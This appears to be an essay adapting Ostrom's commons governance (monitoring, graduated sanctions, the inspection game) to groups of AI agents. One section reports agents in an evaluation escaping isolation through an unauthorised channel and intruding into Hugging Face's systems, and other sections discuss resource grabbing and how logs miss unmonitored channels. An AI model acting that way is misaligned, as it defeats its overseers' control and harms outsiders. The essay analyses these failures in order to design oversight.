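# Monitoring and Graduated Sanctions in Self-Governed Commons as a Template for AI Agent Populations

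## Shared resources, Ostrom's findings and the proposal for AI agents

A commons institution is a set of rules, monitors and penalties by which the users of a shared resource govern it themselves. Villages in Switzerland, Spain, Japan and the Philippines have managed pastures, forests and irrigation canals this way, some for centuries. In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) identified features that the lasting institutions shared. Their users monitored one another, punished first offences lightly and repeat offences more severely, and in larger systems set up small enforcement bodies within bigger ones. Researchers have begun to ask whether such institutions could also restrain language-model agents, which are programs in which a large language model chooses and carries out actions over many steps.

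### How users exhaust a shared resource

A common-pool resource is costly to keep people out of, and whatever one person uses is unavailable to others. Free street parking is an example. A city would have to pay for barriers or wardens to keep drivers out, and each parked car leaves one fewer space for other drivers. Ostrom points out that a weather forecast is different because one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else.

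Suppose five people fish a bay that can hold 100 tonnes of fish. Whatever they leave in the water doubles by the next season, up to that cap. If each takes 10 tonnes, 50 remain, the stock grows back to 100, and the fishing can go on indefinitely. If one of them takes 15 instead, 45 tonnes remain and grow to only 90 by the next season. The five must then cut their joint catch from 50 tonnes to 40 for the stock to recover. If they share the cut equally, each catches 2 tonnes less. Over the two seasons, the overfisher catches 3 tonnes more than if everyone had kept to 10, while the group as a whole catches 5 tonnes less.

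If one fisher takes 15 tonnes a season and the other four keep taking 10, the seasons open with 100, 90, 70 and 30 tonnes of fish, and the bay is empty after the fourth. If all five take 15, the fish last only two seasons, and each fisher catches 25 tonnes in all, less than three seasons at 10 tonnes would have brought. In *The Drama of the Commons*, Dietz, Ostrom and colleagues (2002) explain that a user who holds back while neighbours do not loses the short-term benefit, and the resource collapses anyway.

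### Hardin's conclusion and Ostrom's answer

The ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, applied this reasoning to a pasture open to all. Each herder gets the full benefit of an extra animal but bears only a share of the damage from overgrazing, so they all keep adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin's remedies were private property and "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected", for which taxes were his model. On its own, that phrase could include villagers who make and enforce their own rules. But by 1978, Ostrom reports, Hardin recognised only two alternatives to the tragedy, private enterprise and socialism. Anderies and Janssen (2012), in *Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012)*, describe a similar choice, between strict government regulation and privatisation, as the conventional wisdom when Ostrom began studying the problem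 in the early 1980s.

Ostrom answered with cases of inshore fisheries, grazing areas, groundwater basins, irrigation systems and communal forests. Each resource lay within a single country and had between 50 and 15,000 people who depended heavily on it for their income. She drew eight design principles from the cases that had lasted. The right-hand column marks the four on which the proposal for AI agents mainly rests.

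| Principle | What it requires | Central to the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | The rules fix who may use the resource and where it begins and ends. | Yes |
| 2. Fit with local conditions | Limits on taking suit the place and match what users must contribute. | |
| 3. Collective choice | Most people bound by the rules can help to change them. | |
| 4. Monitoring | Those who check the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them. | Yes |
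| 5. Graduated sanctions | Penalties rise with the seriousness of the offence and depend on its context. | Yes |
| 6. Conflict resolution | Users and officials can settle disputes quickly and cheaply. | |
| 7. Right to organise | Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make rules. | |
| 8. Nesting | In larger systems, small bodies govern and enforce inside bigger ones. | Yes |

In Ostrom's account, the principles together make it safe for each user to promise to keep the rules as long as most of the others do. Monitoring lets users see whether the others are complying, and penalties keep occasional cheating from setting off a general collapse in compliance.

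Ostrom wrote her eight principles to summarise commons she had chosen for their endurance, so those cases cannot test the principles. The failed cases are more informative, and none of them showed more than three of the eight. The fishery at Mawelle in Sri Lanka had monitors and rules suited to the place, but it had no clear limit on who could fish, and it failed. That is a reason to be wary of copying the monitoring principle without the one on boundaries. However, the failed cases were few and not a random sample, and Ostrom called her list "still quite speculative".

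Larger comparisons have since supported the general point that users can govern themselves well. *Reformulating the Commons* (Ostrom, 2000) reports an analysis of 150 irrigation systems in Nepal. Systems governed by farmers did better than government systems in physical condition, water supply and crops, and the form of governance explained more of the difference than system size or terrain did. *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom et al., 1999) compares neighbouring grasslands in China and Mongolia. More than a third of the Chinese section had degraded, compared with only a tenth of the Mongolian section, where a traditional form of group property survived, though the two countries differ in many other ways. Neither comparison isolates the effect of graduated sanctions or nesting, so the evidence is stronger for self-government as a whole than for any single part of it.

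Ostrom accepted that Hardin's model predicts well where people care little about the future, distrust one another, act independently and cannot communicate or bind themselves to an agreement. She gave the collapse of the Pacific sardine and Antarctic blue whale fisheries as examples. In her later laboratory experiments, people who could not communicate failed to cooperate, as standard theory predicts, but Anderies and Janssen report that even informal talk was enough for groups to solve the problem.

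### What AI agents share, and why they might take too much

AI agents already draw on common pools. Ostrom included mainframe computers, whose users take processing time, among her examples in 1990 and later added the Internet. Today one company's agents may share a cluster of processors and a request quota, the number of calls an online service accepts from one customer in a given time. Code repositories and websites are less obvious cases, since copying a file takes nothing from anyone. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, adopts Ostrom and Charlotte Hess's answer that the work and equipment behind shared information are limited even when the information is not. A repository's maintainers can review only so many proposed changes in a day, and a web server can answer only so many requests at once.

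The bay is an imperfect model for some of these resources. A request quota refills every minute no matter how much the agents used in the previous minute, so overuse creates only a temporary queue. Ostrom similarly distinguished crowding on a bridge from overfishing that destroys a fishery's ability to renew itself. A repository whose volunteers give up because they receive too many machine-written submissions would be closer to the fishery.

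Resource grabbing means taking more compute, money, data or access than the rules or one's task allows. The usual argument for expecting it from AI agents is that more resources help with almost any goal, whether or not the agent is greedy. An agent repairing a program can try more repairs at once with more processors, and an agent comparing prices can cover more shops by sending more requests. An agent that is good at finding ways to succeed will therefore tend to come across the option of taking more than its share. How often it will act on that option is much less clear, because many tasks need far less than the agent's allowance and training can teach an agent to respect limits.

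*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes a large case of overreach by AI agents, which occurred in July 2026 among roughly 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but they found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over it, dividing up tasks and developing shared conventions. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get information about how the evaluation worked. The episode is better evidence of overreach than of a tragedy of the commons, in which users compete for a dwindling stock, because these agents worked together to gain access. It also complicates the lesson of the laboratory experiments, since communication helped the agents cooperate in breaking the rules.

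### The proposal as a chain of claims

Carried over to AI, Ostrom's arrangement would have agents that share a resource check one another's use of it, impose small penalties for first offences and larger ones for repeated offences, and pass the cases they cannot handle to a larger body. For this to hold resource grabbing in check, five things have to be true:

1. Some agent or monitor sees the overreach.
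2. Someone who knows of it is willing to bear the cost of punishing it.
3. The penalty bites, meaning that the offender would have done better to keep to the rules.
4. The offender is identifiable, and stays identifiable, so that a second offence counts as a second offence.
5. All this happens before the offender has done its damage or grown too strong to punish.

A chain of claims like this is less likely to hold than any single claim in it. If each claim held nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about six times in ten. Nesting could improve those odds, since a larger body may catch what a smaller one misses, but only if the two do not fail for the same reasons.

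There are several proposals for bringing institutions to groups of AI agents. The writer David Brin has proposed that AIs hold one another to account, and *Virtual Agent Economies* treats the dealings among agents as an economy that people can design. The proposal closest to the study of commons is *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper by Huang, Truong and colleagues (2026) at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They call the tools, finite resources and decision authority that agents share "artificial commons". Their poster gives open-source codebases, public databases and compute as examples. They expect these commons to have the familiar problems of human commons, such as free riding and overuse, as well as problems that enforcement creates, such as one punishment setting off another.

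Huang and colleagues' main argument is that safety researchers should evaluate the "model-in-institution", a model together with the rules under which it works. Current alignment training aims at appropriate responses to humans, but agents that each pass a test of such responses can still do harm as a group. Researchers would run groups of agents through repeated dilemmas while varying the model, the resource, the mix of agents, how rules are enforced and how agents can return to cooperation after an offence.

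The ICML paper concentrates on sanctions because they give rules consequences. It argues that a sanction's effectiveness depends on whether the agents can tell what it was for, whether it is legitimate and proportionate, and whether anyone can reverse it, and it denies that agent societies need more punishment. This is close to Ostrom's view that a large fine on a person in unusual difficulty may breed resentment and make that person less willing to conform. *Institutional AI* (2026) puts more weight on incentives. It proposes a "governance graph" that sets out norms, monitoring, prizes, sanctions and enforcement roles in order to change which actions benefit the agents. Designers could build such a system without giving the agents any say in its rules, but it would lack the collective choice that Ostrom found in the lasting human cases. The ICML paper is a research agenda, so it leaves open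 whether any of these arrangements would work.

### Small, slow and human

The main reason to doubt that Ostrom's findings apply to AI agents is the kind of community she studied. Her populations had stayed stable over long periods, without great differences in wealth, skill or ethnicity. Their members farmed the same plots year after year and expected their grandchildren to inherit them, and a reputation for reliability was worth protecting. Time and identity look like harder obstacles for agents than size, which alone may not be a problem, since the 1,200 agents of July 2026 would fit within her range of 50 to 15,000 users.

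Little of this carries over by default. An operator can copy an agent, replace it or change its configuration, which, as Törnberg argues, weakens reputation and makes sanctions harder to enforce. Short lives also weaken the motive for building institutions at all. Ostrom wrote that motive as an inequality: a user *i* has reason to support new rules only if

*D*ᵢ > *C*₁ᵢ + *C*₂ᵢ + *C*₃ᵢ

where *D*ᵢ is the expected gain over the old rules, *C*₁ᵢ the cost of working out new ones, *C*₂ᵢ the short-term cost of changing one's habits and *C*₃ᵢ the long-term cost of monitoring and upkeep. For a farmer the gain runs over decades. For an agent that exists for one afternoon's task it may be close to nothing, unless its designers give it a reason to care about the agents that come after it. Speed is a further worry, because even human users may fail to adapt when a resource changes quickly.

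Ostrom also left out cases in which users could do major harm to outsiders, which is an important limit when applying her findings to AI agents. A fishing village has more reason to stop a member who is emptying the bay than one who robs the next village and shares the proceeds. The intrusion into Hugging Face was a harm to outsiders. Törnberg would make an identifiable person or organisation answerable for what agents do, with records of the agents' actions and the models behind them. This would put part of the enforcement outside the agent population.

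## Monitoring: how users watch one another and what it costs

Monitoring means checking what each user takes and whether it breaks the rules, which someone has to do before anyone can punish a violation. In every lasting commons that Ostrom described, the users did much of this themselves. This is surprising because a farmer who watches a canal gives up an evening, while everyone who draws on the canal benefits if a thief stays away, which suggests that nobody would volunteer. Ostrom inferred that monitoring must be less of a burden to users than theorists had assumed, or benefit them more, or both.

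### Watching as a by-product of use

Around Valencia, Spain, the Turia River feeds eight main canals, and most farms cover less than a hectare. In an ordinary dry season, water passes from farm to farm in a fixed order from the head of the canal. When it reaches a farmer, he opens his gate and takes what his crops need, provided he wastes none. He cannot know exactly when the water will come, because that depends on how much the farmers ahead of him take, and if he is absent he has to wait for the next round. So he works near the canal as his turn approaches. From there he can see whether the farmer ahead of him is letting the water run too long, and that farmer can see whether he opens his own gate early, so neither makes a special trip to watch the other.

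Ostrom calls this kind of monitoring a by-product of using the resource. It works because the rotation brings together the two people who lose most from each other's cheating. In Murcia and Orihuela, two irrigated plains further south, each turn lasts a set time, so it is easier to recognise someone overstaying there than someone wasting water in Valencia.

The Swiss village of Törbel, with about 600 people, has had a rule since 1517 that nobody may send more cows to the summer pasture than they can feed through the winter. Herdsmen look after all the cows together, and each family's animals have to be counted at the start of the summer anyway to decide how much cheese the family will receive. The same count would reveal a family that sent too many. The timber rules work similarly. The village forester marks the trees that are ready, the households fell them together and stack the logs in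 roughly equal piles, and a lottery assigns the piles. Nobody may cut wood at any other time of year, so a villager in the forest with an axe then is plainly breaking the rules.

Japanese villages used the calendar in the same way. The political scientist Margaret McKean studied three of them, Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanoka, which kept their common mountain land closed except on set days. In one village, each household sent a single adult to cut winter fodder. The cutters waited for the temple bell, lined up at one end of their zone and advanced together, swinging their sickles in step. They did this for safety, but it also put everyone in full view of the others.

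By-product monitoring depends on users being near one another when cheating is tempting. This is true at a canal gate, but much less so deep in a forest on a day when nobody else has a reason to be there. Most of the communities therefore also had guards.

### Who paid the guards

Most of the Japanese villages hired "detectives", who patrolled the commons every day on horseback, in pairs. A detective who caught an intruder could demand cash and sake and keep both. Some villages treated the post as a high honour for a young man. Others rotated it among all the eligible men, and one had no detectives but allowed anybody to report an offence. People grew impatient in the days just before the mountain opened, so the detectives expected more intruders then and collected plenty of sake.

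Guards elsewhere also earned something from each offender they caught. The official who enforced Törbel's grazing rule kept half of the fines he imposed. In medieval Castellón, an irrigated plain run much like Valencia's, a third of each fine went to the accuser and the rest to the syndic, the elected head of the canal. In Valencia, the farmers paid the ditch-riders who patrolled the canals. Some irrigation societies in the Philippines paid their officials with plots of land where water arrives last. An official who let farmers upstream take too much would have left his own field dry.

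Other people also watched the guards. In Valencia, farmers waiting for water could see what the ditch-rider did. The syndic, who supervised the ditch-riders, had to farm land on the canal himself and could lose his position if the farmers thought he was handling the water unfairly. Anyone could complain to the water court, which met every Thursday outside the cathedral in front of other farmers. Several people therefore had a chance to notice favours between a guard and his neighbours, though favours were still possible. Ostrom thought this overlap made the arrangement sturdier, since another watcher could still notice a theft that one had missed.

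Castellón's books of fines, which offer rare evidence of how well this worked, record 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486, more than one a day. About two-thirds of the cases came from guards and the rest from farmers, so farmers did accuse one another. Some 42% of the fines were for taking water, and most of the others were for damage such as flooding a road. Two-thirds of the people fined in a year appeared in the book only once.

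Ostrom used the books to estimate how often people stole. About 1,000 households each had some 25 chances a year to take water out of turn, or 25,000 chances in all, and the books recorded roughly 200 thefts, a rate of 0.8%. The guards surely missed some, but even if they missed three thefts in four, farmers stole on only about 3% of their chances, even though a single theft in a dry season could save a whole crop.

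### The inspection game

Game theorists use a simple model called the inspection game to describe the contest between a possible thief and a possible monitor. A thief gains *g* by taking extra water and loses *S* if the monitor checks. The monitor loses *c* by checking and gains *r* by catching a thief. We assume that *S* is larger than *g* and *r* is larger than *c*, since otherwise the thief would always steal or the monitor would never check.

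If nobody stole, the monitor would only lose by checking and would stop. Stealing would then be free and thefts would rise, until checking paid again and frequent checks scared the thieves off. The only stable outcome is a mixture, in which each side acts just often enough to leave the other indifferent. Let *q* be the share of occasions on which the monitor checks and *t* the share on which the thief steals. Stealing brings the thief *g* − *qS* on average, and checking brings the monitor *tr* − *c*. Setting both to zero gives

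*q* = *g*/*S* and *t* = *c*/*r*

With *g* = 4, *S* = 20, *c* = 1 and *r* = 10, the monitor checks 20% of the time and the thief steals 10% of the time.

The thief's gain and fine determine how often the monitor checks, and the monitor's cost and reward determine how often the thief steals. If the fine doubles to 40, theft falls at first, but checking is then no longer worthwhile, so the monitor does less of it. Checks settle at half their earlier rate, and theft returns to its earlier level. Halving the cost of a check, by contrast, halves theft, because checking is then worthwhile even when theft is rarer.

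| Change from the starting values | Checking rate | Theft rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% |
| The fine doubles | 10% | 10% |
| A check costs half as much | 20% | 5% |
| The fine doubles and the monitor keeps half of it | 10% | 5% |
| A check reveals only half of the thefts | 40% | 20% |

The fourth row shows that theft depends on how the monitor is paid. In the starting case, his reward *r* happens to be half the fine *S*, the same share that Törbel's official kept. If he still keeps half when the fine doubles, his reward doubles too, and theft falls by half. Bigger fines therefore leave theft unchanged only when the monitor's reward does not depend on the fine. But a monitor paid for each offence he catches earns nothing when everyone behaves, so he has no wish to see theft disappear and may be tempted to invent offences.

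The model also helps explain why by-product monitoring matters so much. If watching is worth *v* to the monitor whether or not anyone is stealing, the theft rate becomes (*c* − *v*)/*r*. If *v* is 0.5, theft falls from 10% to 5%, and if *v* is larger than *c*, the monitor watches all the time and nobody steals. A farmer who has to wait at the gate anyway is close to that situation. Ostrom noted that watching is also useful when it finds no cheating, because the farmer learns that it is safe to keep complying.

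Castellón's low theft rate fits this account better than one based on money. If thieves and monitors had behaved exactly as in the basic game, a theft rate of 0.8% would imply that a catch was worth 125 times the cost of a check. A rate of 3.2% would still imply about 31 times the cost. Yet fines were a few pennies at most, and the accuser received a third of the fine. Either watching cost almost nothing or people had other reasons to watch and to comply, such as pride, honour and the embarrassment of a public hearing, and probably both were true.

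Franz Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Irrigation Institutions and the Games Irrigators Play*, applied the model to an irrigation canal. One farmer takes a turn and decides whether to steal water, while several others wait and each decide whether to watch. Watching does not always reveal a theft. Weissing and Ostrom found that some stealing persists as long as watching takes time or effort. Having several potential watchers does not prevent this, since each can leave the job to the others. The amount of stealing depends on what watchers gain from discovering a theft and how likely they are to discover one.

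The last row of the table shows a simplified case in which checks miss some thefts. If a check reveals a theft with probability *d*, the checking rate becomes *g*/(*dS*) and the theft rate becomes *c*/(*dr*). Both rates double when *d* is one half. If *d* is below *g*/*S*, which is one in five here, stealing is still worthwhile even if the monitor checks every time.

Breen and Tavoni, in *Guards vs Vigilantes*, compared punishment by fellow users with punishment by guards whom the users fund through a tax. Guards could prevent all overuse under a wider range of conditions than fellow users could. But they could also lock in an outcome in which everyone keeps overusing the resource and paying the penalty.

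A monitor can do better than the basic game suggests by committing to a checking rate in advance. If the monitor commits to checking a quarter of the time, a thief can expect to lose 5 in fines for a gain of 4, and so has no reason to steal. This satisfies the deterrence condition, that the chance of being caught times the penalty exceeds the gain. But the monitor then catches nobody and still bears the cost of every check. A guard who lives on fines will soon check less often, so a village that wants this result has to pay a wage and make sure the guard does the checks.

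### Forests with and without monitoring

The largest body of field evidence comes from forests. *Local Enforcement and Better Forests* (Clark Gibson, John Williams and Ostrom, 2005) compared 178 groups of forest users. Groups that regularly monitored their forest and penalised offenders tended to have forests in better condition. The relationship held after the study controlled for how much members depended on the forest, whether they had a formal organisation, and their social capital, meaning the trust and ties among them.

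Ashwini Chhatre and Arun Agrawal (2008) found a similar result in *Forest Commons and Local Enforcement*, using data on 152 forests in nine countries. Forests with more local enforcement were more likely to be regenerating, after allowing for forest size, number of users and commercial value. In both studies, however, enforcement includes penalties as well as monitoring, so neither shows how much monitoring achieves on its own.

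In *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld (2010) studied 49 forest user groups in Ethiopia. They had 679 members play an anonymous game for money to identify conditional cooperators, people who contribute to a common fund if others do. Groups with more conditional cooperators had healthier forests and spent more time on patrol. Pedrazzini, Gurtner and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, report that about half the participants in experiments of this type are conditional cooperators, while about a third are consistently selfish. The Ethiopian result supports Ostrom's idea that people watch one another partly to decide whether to keep cooperating.

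In *Past management affects success of current joint forestry management institutions in Tajikistan*, however, Haider, Neusel and colleagues (2018) surveyed 35 forests in the Pamir Mountains and included monitoring and knowledge of penalties among the possible explanations for the forests' condition. They found only two factors associated with better forests, which were the forest's history of use and the number of tenants for its size.

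None of these comparisons can show that monitoring caused the difference. A community with a good forest has more to protect and so more reason to patrol it. A well-led community may both patrol its forest and look after it in other ways. Controlling for trust and formal organisation only partly solves this problem, because researchers can control only for the traits they measured.

### Experiments in six countries

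Slough, Rubenson and colleagues ran coordinated randomised trials to separate cause from correlation, published in 2021 as *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*. They introduced monitoring in 400 randomly chosen communities and compared these with 347 others. According to Purohit's brief of the same title, monitors trained and paid through the trials reported on the resource for at least a year, and the other residents received the results through meetings, fliers or posters.

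| Country | Resource | Main threat | Communities with monitoring | Comparison communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 80 | 40 |
| China | Surface water | Pollution | 80 | 80 |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 81 | 80 |
| Liberia | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 60 |
| Peru | Forest | Extraction by outsiders | 39 | 37 |
| Uganda | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 50 |

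Overall, monitoring in the trials reduced use of the resource and raised users' knowledge and satisfaction, all by modest amounts. It had no consistent effect on residents' norms against overuse or their willingness to help protect the resource, which rose in Liberia and fell in Peru. These results are the best evidence that monitoring has an effect of its own and that an outside organisation can introduce it. However, the trials tested paid monitoring over about a year, so they provide little evidence on whether villagers would keep watching once the payments stopped.

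Community monitoring had one of its larger effects in Peru. *Satellite based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring in the Peruvian Amazon* (2022) describes how each Indigenous community chose three monitors, who received training, pay and a smartphone map of recent tree loss detected by satellite, so they knew where in a large territory to patrol. According to Scientific American, communities with the programme lost 8.4 fewer hectares of forest in the first year than communities without it, a reduction of 52%. In the second year the difference shrank to 3.3 hectares. The researchers suggested that a government campaign against coca growing had discouraged clearing everywhere that year. Most of the benefit came in the communities under the greatest threat, which fits the common-sense view that monitoring can do little where few people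 break the rules.

Many communities in rural Brazil hardly took up groundwater monitoring. Groundwater is out of sight, and Purohit reports that the instruments meant to measure it did not work everywhere. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* found that communities were also less likely to monitor where their leaders or residents struggled to coordinate. In the terms of the inspection game, *c* was high and *d* was low before monitoring began.

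The Ugandan trial is the most troubling for the proposal to copy Ostrom's principles. Eisenbarth, Graham and Rigterink (2021), in *Can community monitoring save the commons?*, chose villages that already had clear boundaries, negotiated rules, graduated sanctions and ways to settle disputes. Outsiders did most of the patrolling, so the experiment came close to adding the one missing part, monitoring by the villagers themselves. Six residents in each monitored village learned to record felled trees, cut branches, grazing and charcoal-making along paths into the forest. Each month they presented their findings at a village meeting.

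The monitors sent in nine reports on average over twelve months. In a survey, 74% of households in the monitored villages said that somebody measured the forest, compared with 28% in the others. But the main index of forest use barely changed, and satellite images suggested why. In the area around the monitored paths, 0.2% of the forest disappeared, against 0.4% in the comparison villages, a saving of about 450 square metres per village. In the less closely watched forest nearby and next to neighbouring villages, the monitored villages had about 12,600 square metres of additional loss, 28 times the saving.

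Eisenbarth and colleagues tentatively conclude that some villagers moved their cutting elsewhere for fear of penalties. The estimated reduction in forest loss around the monitored paths is statistically fragile, but the evidence of additional loss elsewhere is stronger. An evaluation limited to the paths would have recorded a small success. Some of the additional loss occurred in forest beside villages that had no part in the arrangement.

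### What logs can and cannot reveal

With software, checking can take very little effort. A computing cluster can record which agent used which processor and for how long, and a program can compare the record with each agent's allowance. Farmers in Alicante, another irrigated plain in eastern Spain, applied the same principle before computers existed. One employee accounted for the water from the time it left the basins until it reached a ditch-rider, who had to account for every delivery. The irrigators' organisation posted the names and amounts on a board outside the tavern, where anyone who suspected a neighbour could check them.

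In the inspection game, cutting the cost of a check from 1 to 0.01 would reduce theft from 10% to 0.1%. A program can also keep checking at a fixed rate when it catches nobody, whereas a guard who lives on fines would lose interest. For some resources, checking becomes unnecessary because an operator can set a limit that cuts an agent off when its time is up, like a canal gate that closes by itself.

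All this applies only to acts that the log records. A log that covered only authorised channels would have contained none of the messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged in July 2026. The Ugandan trial also suggests that if an operator carefully logs one cluster, agents looking for more compute may turn to unmonitored services. If the operator then sees fewer violations on the cluster, it cannot tell from that log alone whether overreach has fallen or moved elsewhere.

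A recorded act may also be hard to recognise as an offence. An agent that starts 40 jobs at once may be hogging the cluster or doing exactly what its task requires, and the log looks the same in both cases. This makes *d* low, and making checks easier does not raise it. In the example above, if fewer than one offence in five looks wrong when a monitor examines it, an agent gains by stealing even when the monitor examines everything.

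The mountain villages dealt with this through their rules. Anyone on a closed mountain was in the wrong whatever their purpose, so a detective did not have to judge how much wood was too much. Operators can do the same by giving each agent a time window and a list of services, so that any use beyond these is clearly an offence. But rules that are easy to monitor can be bad rules. A detective in Hirano once found thirty people on the closed mountain, among them the heads of leading families. They were cutting poles for their vegetables because they thought the village headman had set the opening day too late and feared the plants would die before then. The village still fined them, but took a donation to the school instead of the usual payment in sake. An automatic limit would have kept them off the mountain even if their vegetables died as a result.

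By-product monitoring can also happen in software. An agent waiting for a processor can see that the job ahead of it is running over, and it has a reason to report the overrun if the delay affects its own task. It loses that reason when plenty of processors are free or when the agents share a goal, as they did in July 2026.

### Wikipedia's anti-vandalism bot

Wikipedia has more experience than most institutions with automated monitoring of a shared resource. Anyone can edit most of its articles, and the site records every change publicly. The limited resource is the time of the volunteers who check those changes. Since 2010, a program called ClueBot NG has helped them on the English-language edition by using machine learning to estimate how likely an edit is to be vandalism. If the estimate is high enough, the program restores the previous version, usually within seconds.

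The bot also warns the editor, following the four steps that human volunteers use. The first warning says that the edit may have been an honest mistake. The second leaves this out, the third tells the editor to stop, and the fourth says that another offence may lead to a block. The bot checks which warnings the editor has already received and issues the next one. If the vandalism continues after the fourth, it reports the editor to the administrators, volunteers who decide whether to impose the most serious penalty, a block.

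Even with a record of every edit, the bot misses most vandalism. Its operators say on its Wikipedia page that they limit wrongful reversals to 0.1% of good edits, and that the bot catches about 40% of vandalism at this setting. An earlier limit of 0.25% let it catch about 55%. Suppose that 5,000 of every 100,000 edits are vandalism. The stricter setting would remove about 2,000 of them and wrongly undo 95 good edits. The looser one would remove 2,750 and wrongly undo nearly 240. Each wrongful reversal may drive away a well-meaning newcomer, and the operators chose to leave more of the vandalism for people to handle.

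*When the Levee Breaks* (R. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker, 2013)ompares periods when the bot was running with four outages in the first half of 2011, each lasting from a few days to a few weeks. Without the bot, the typical time before someone reversed a bad edit nearly doubled. Editors did eventually get to the bad edits, so the bot mainly made reversals faster. Wikipedia had several layers of reviewers, some using software to scan recent changes and others checking articles they cared about, and the slower layers took over the bot's work. This resembles the overlap between guards and farmers in Valencia.

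ClueBot NG was still patrolling the English Wikipedia in 2025. By then the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the encyclopedia, had built a similar tool, Automoderator, for other language editions. Volunteers on each edition can set how cautious it is.

Vandalism is easier to undo than resource grabbing. Reversing a bad edit restores the article, so a delay of a few hours does limited harm. But nobody can recover processor time that an agent has already used, or be sure of getting back every copy of a database. A monitor that finds evidence of these offences a day later can help identify the offender but cannot undo the loss.

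## Graduated sanctions: how a rising scale of penalties works

The rules of Castellón's canals allowed large fines, but the recorded fines never exceeded a few pennies. The Japanese villages had written scales of penalties, from a payment in sake to banishment, and their detectives also started with the lightest. Starting this low seems like a weakness of graduated sanctions, because a user who knows that a first offence brings almost no penalty has little reason not to commit one.

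### Why first offences drew light penalties

In a dry season, a farmer who waited for his next legal turn could lose a crop that the water passing his gate would have saved. A harsh fine for taking that water out of turn could cause the resentment Ostrom warned of. Castellón's officials varied the fine with the gravity of the offence, the state of the economy and probably the farmer's ability to pay. The historian Thomas Glick, who studied the books, thought this made a rigid rotation somewhat more flexible, because a farmer in real need could take the water, suffer some humiliation and pay little. Low fines also let the guards do their work without making enemies of the farmers.

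Other breaches were mistakes. A farmer can flood a road by closing his gate too late. A guard who finds one breach often cannot tell whether it was deliberate. Suppose that 90 of 100 irrigators break a rule only by accident, in one rotation out of 100, while the other 10 do it on purpose in one rotation out of 10. In an average rotation, the honest majority commits 0.9 breaches and the cheats commit 1.0, so a single breach is weak evidence of bad intent. If the same person breaks the rules in two given rotations, the chance that he is one of the honest 90 drops to 8%, and with three, to 1%. A heavy penalty for a third breach therefore falls almost entirely on cheats, while a heavy penalty for a first breach would fall on the two groups about equally.

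An offender also learns from a small fine that the guards notice breaches, and so probably notice his neighbours' too. The political scientist Margaret Levi used the term "quasi-voluntary compliance" for the behaviour of taxpayers who choose to pay as long as they trust that others are paying. That trust depends on the authorities pursuing those who do not pay. Ostrom applied the term to the users of a commons, whose promise to keep the rules likewise depends on others keeping them. For such a user, the penalty can be smaller than the gain from cheating, as long as it reassures him that others comply too. Everyone will also hear about the breach, so his reputation will depend on how he behaves next.

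People with this attitude can tolerate a good deal of cheating if they understand the reason for it. In one Japanese village during the depression of the 1930s, almost everybody sneaked onto the commons at night and cut trees above the permitted size. Inspectors who saw them kept quiet because they expected the hardship to pass. The offenders took only what they desperately needed, and the commons survived. But this example comes from Ostrom's set of commons that endured, which would exclude any village ruined by the same tolerance.

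Two-thirds of the offenders in a year's book at Castellón appeared only once, 14% appeared twice, 8% three times and only 4% more than five times. This suggests that light fines worked, but the pattern could look similar if the guards missed many thefts. If they caught one theft in four and every thief stole four times a year, 62% of the thieves in the book would appear there only once. The low overall rate of theft is better evidence that something deterred the farmers from stealing, but the books don't show how much of this was due to the fines and how much to constant watching.

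### The deterrence condition and a worked ladder

Some users will cheat whenever it pays, whatever their neighbours do. To stop them, the penalties must meet the deterrence condition. With *p* for the chance of detection, *S* for the penalty and *g* for the gain, it reads

*pS* ≥ *g*

*Institutional AI* applies this condition to firms that divide a market between them instead of competing. The gain is the extra profit per round from collusion, and the penalty *S* includes fines and the profit a firm expects to lose while suspended. In a village, *S* also includes damage to a person's reputation.

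With graduated sanctions, *S* depends on the offender's record. Suppose each offence brings a gain of 4 and monitors detect half of all offences. The first catch brings a warning, the second a fine of 5, the third a fine of 20 and the fourth a suspension. A short-sighted offender considers only the next penalty. With a clean record he risks only a warning, so he offends. After the warning he faces an even chance of paying 5, or 2.5 on average, which is still less than 4, so he offends again. After that fine he faces an even chance of paying 20, or 10 on average, which is more than 4, so he stops.

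It therefore takes two catches to stop him. Monitors catch half of all offences, so on average he commits four, gains 16, loses 5 to penalties and ends up 11 ahead. By chance, one offender in four stops after only two offences because the monitors catch both, while about one in nine commits seven or more.

Graduated sanctions are weaker when detection is less likely, because offenders go longer between penalties and give each penalty less weight when deciding whether to break a rule.

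| Chance of detection | Average cost of risking the fine of 5 | Average cost of risking the fine of 20 | Catches before he stops | Offences on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 5 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 2 | 2.5 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 in 4 | 1.25 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 30 |

In the last row, even the fine of 20 does not deter him. That leaves the suspension, which will deter him only if it would cost him at least 40.

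The village could instead charge a flat fine of 10 for every offence. With a 50% chance of detection, each offence would cost 5 on average, so nobody who weighed the gain against the fine would offend. But if the flat fine works, the only people who still pay it are those who made a mistake or had no real choice. The rising scale spares them, but it lets each cheat get away with a few offences.

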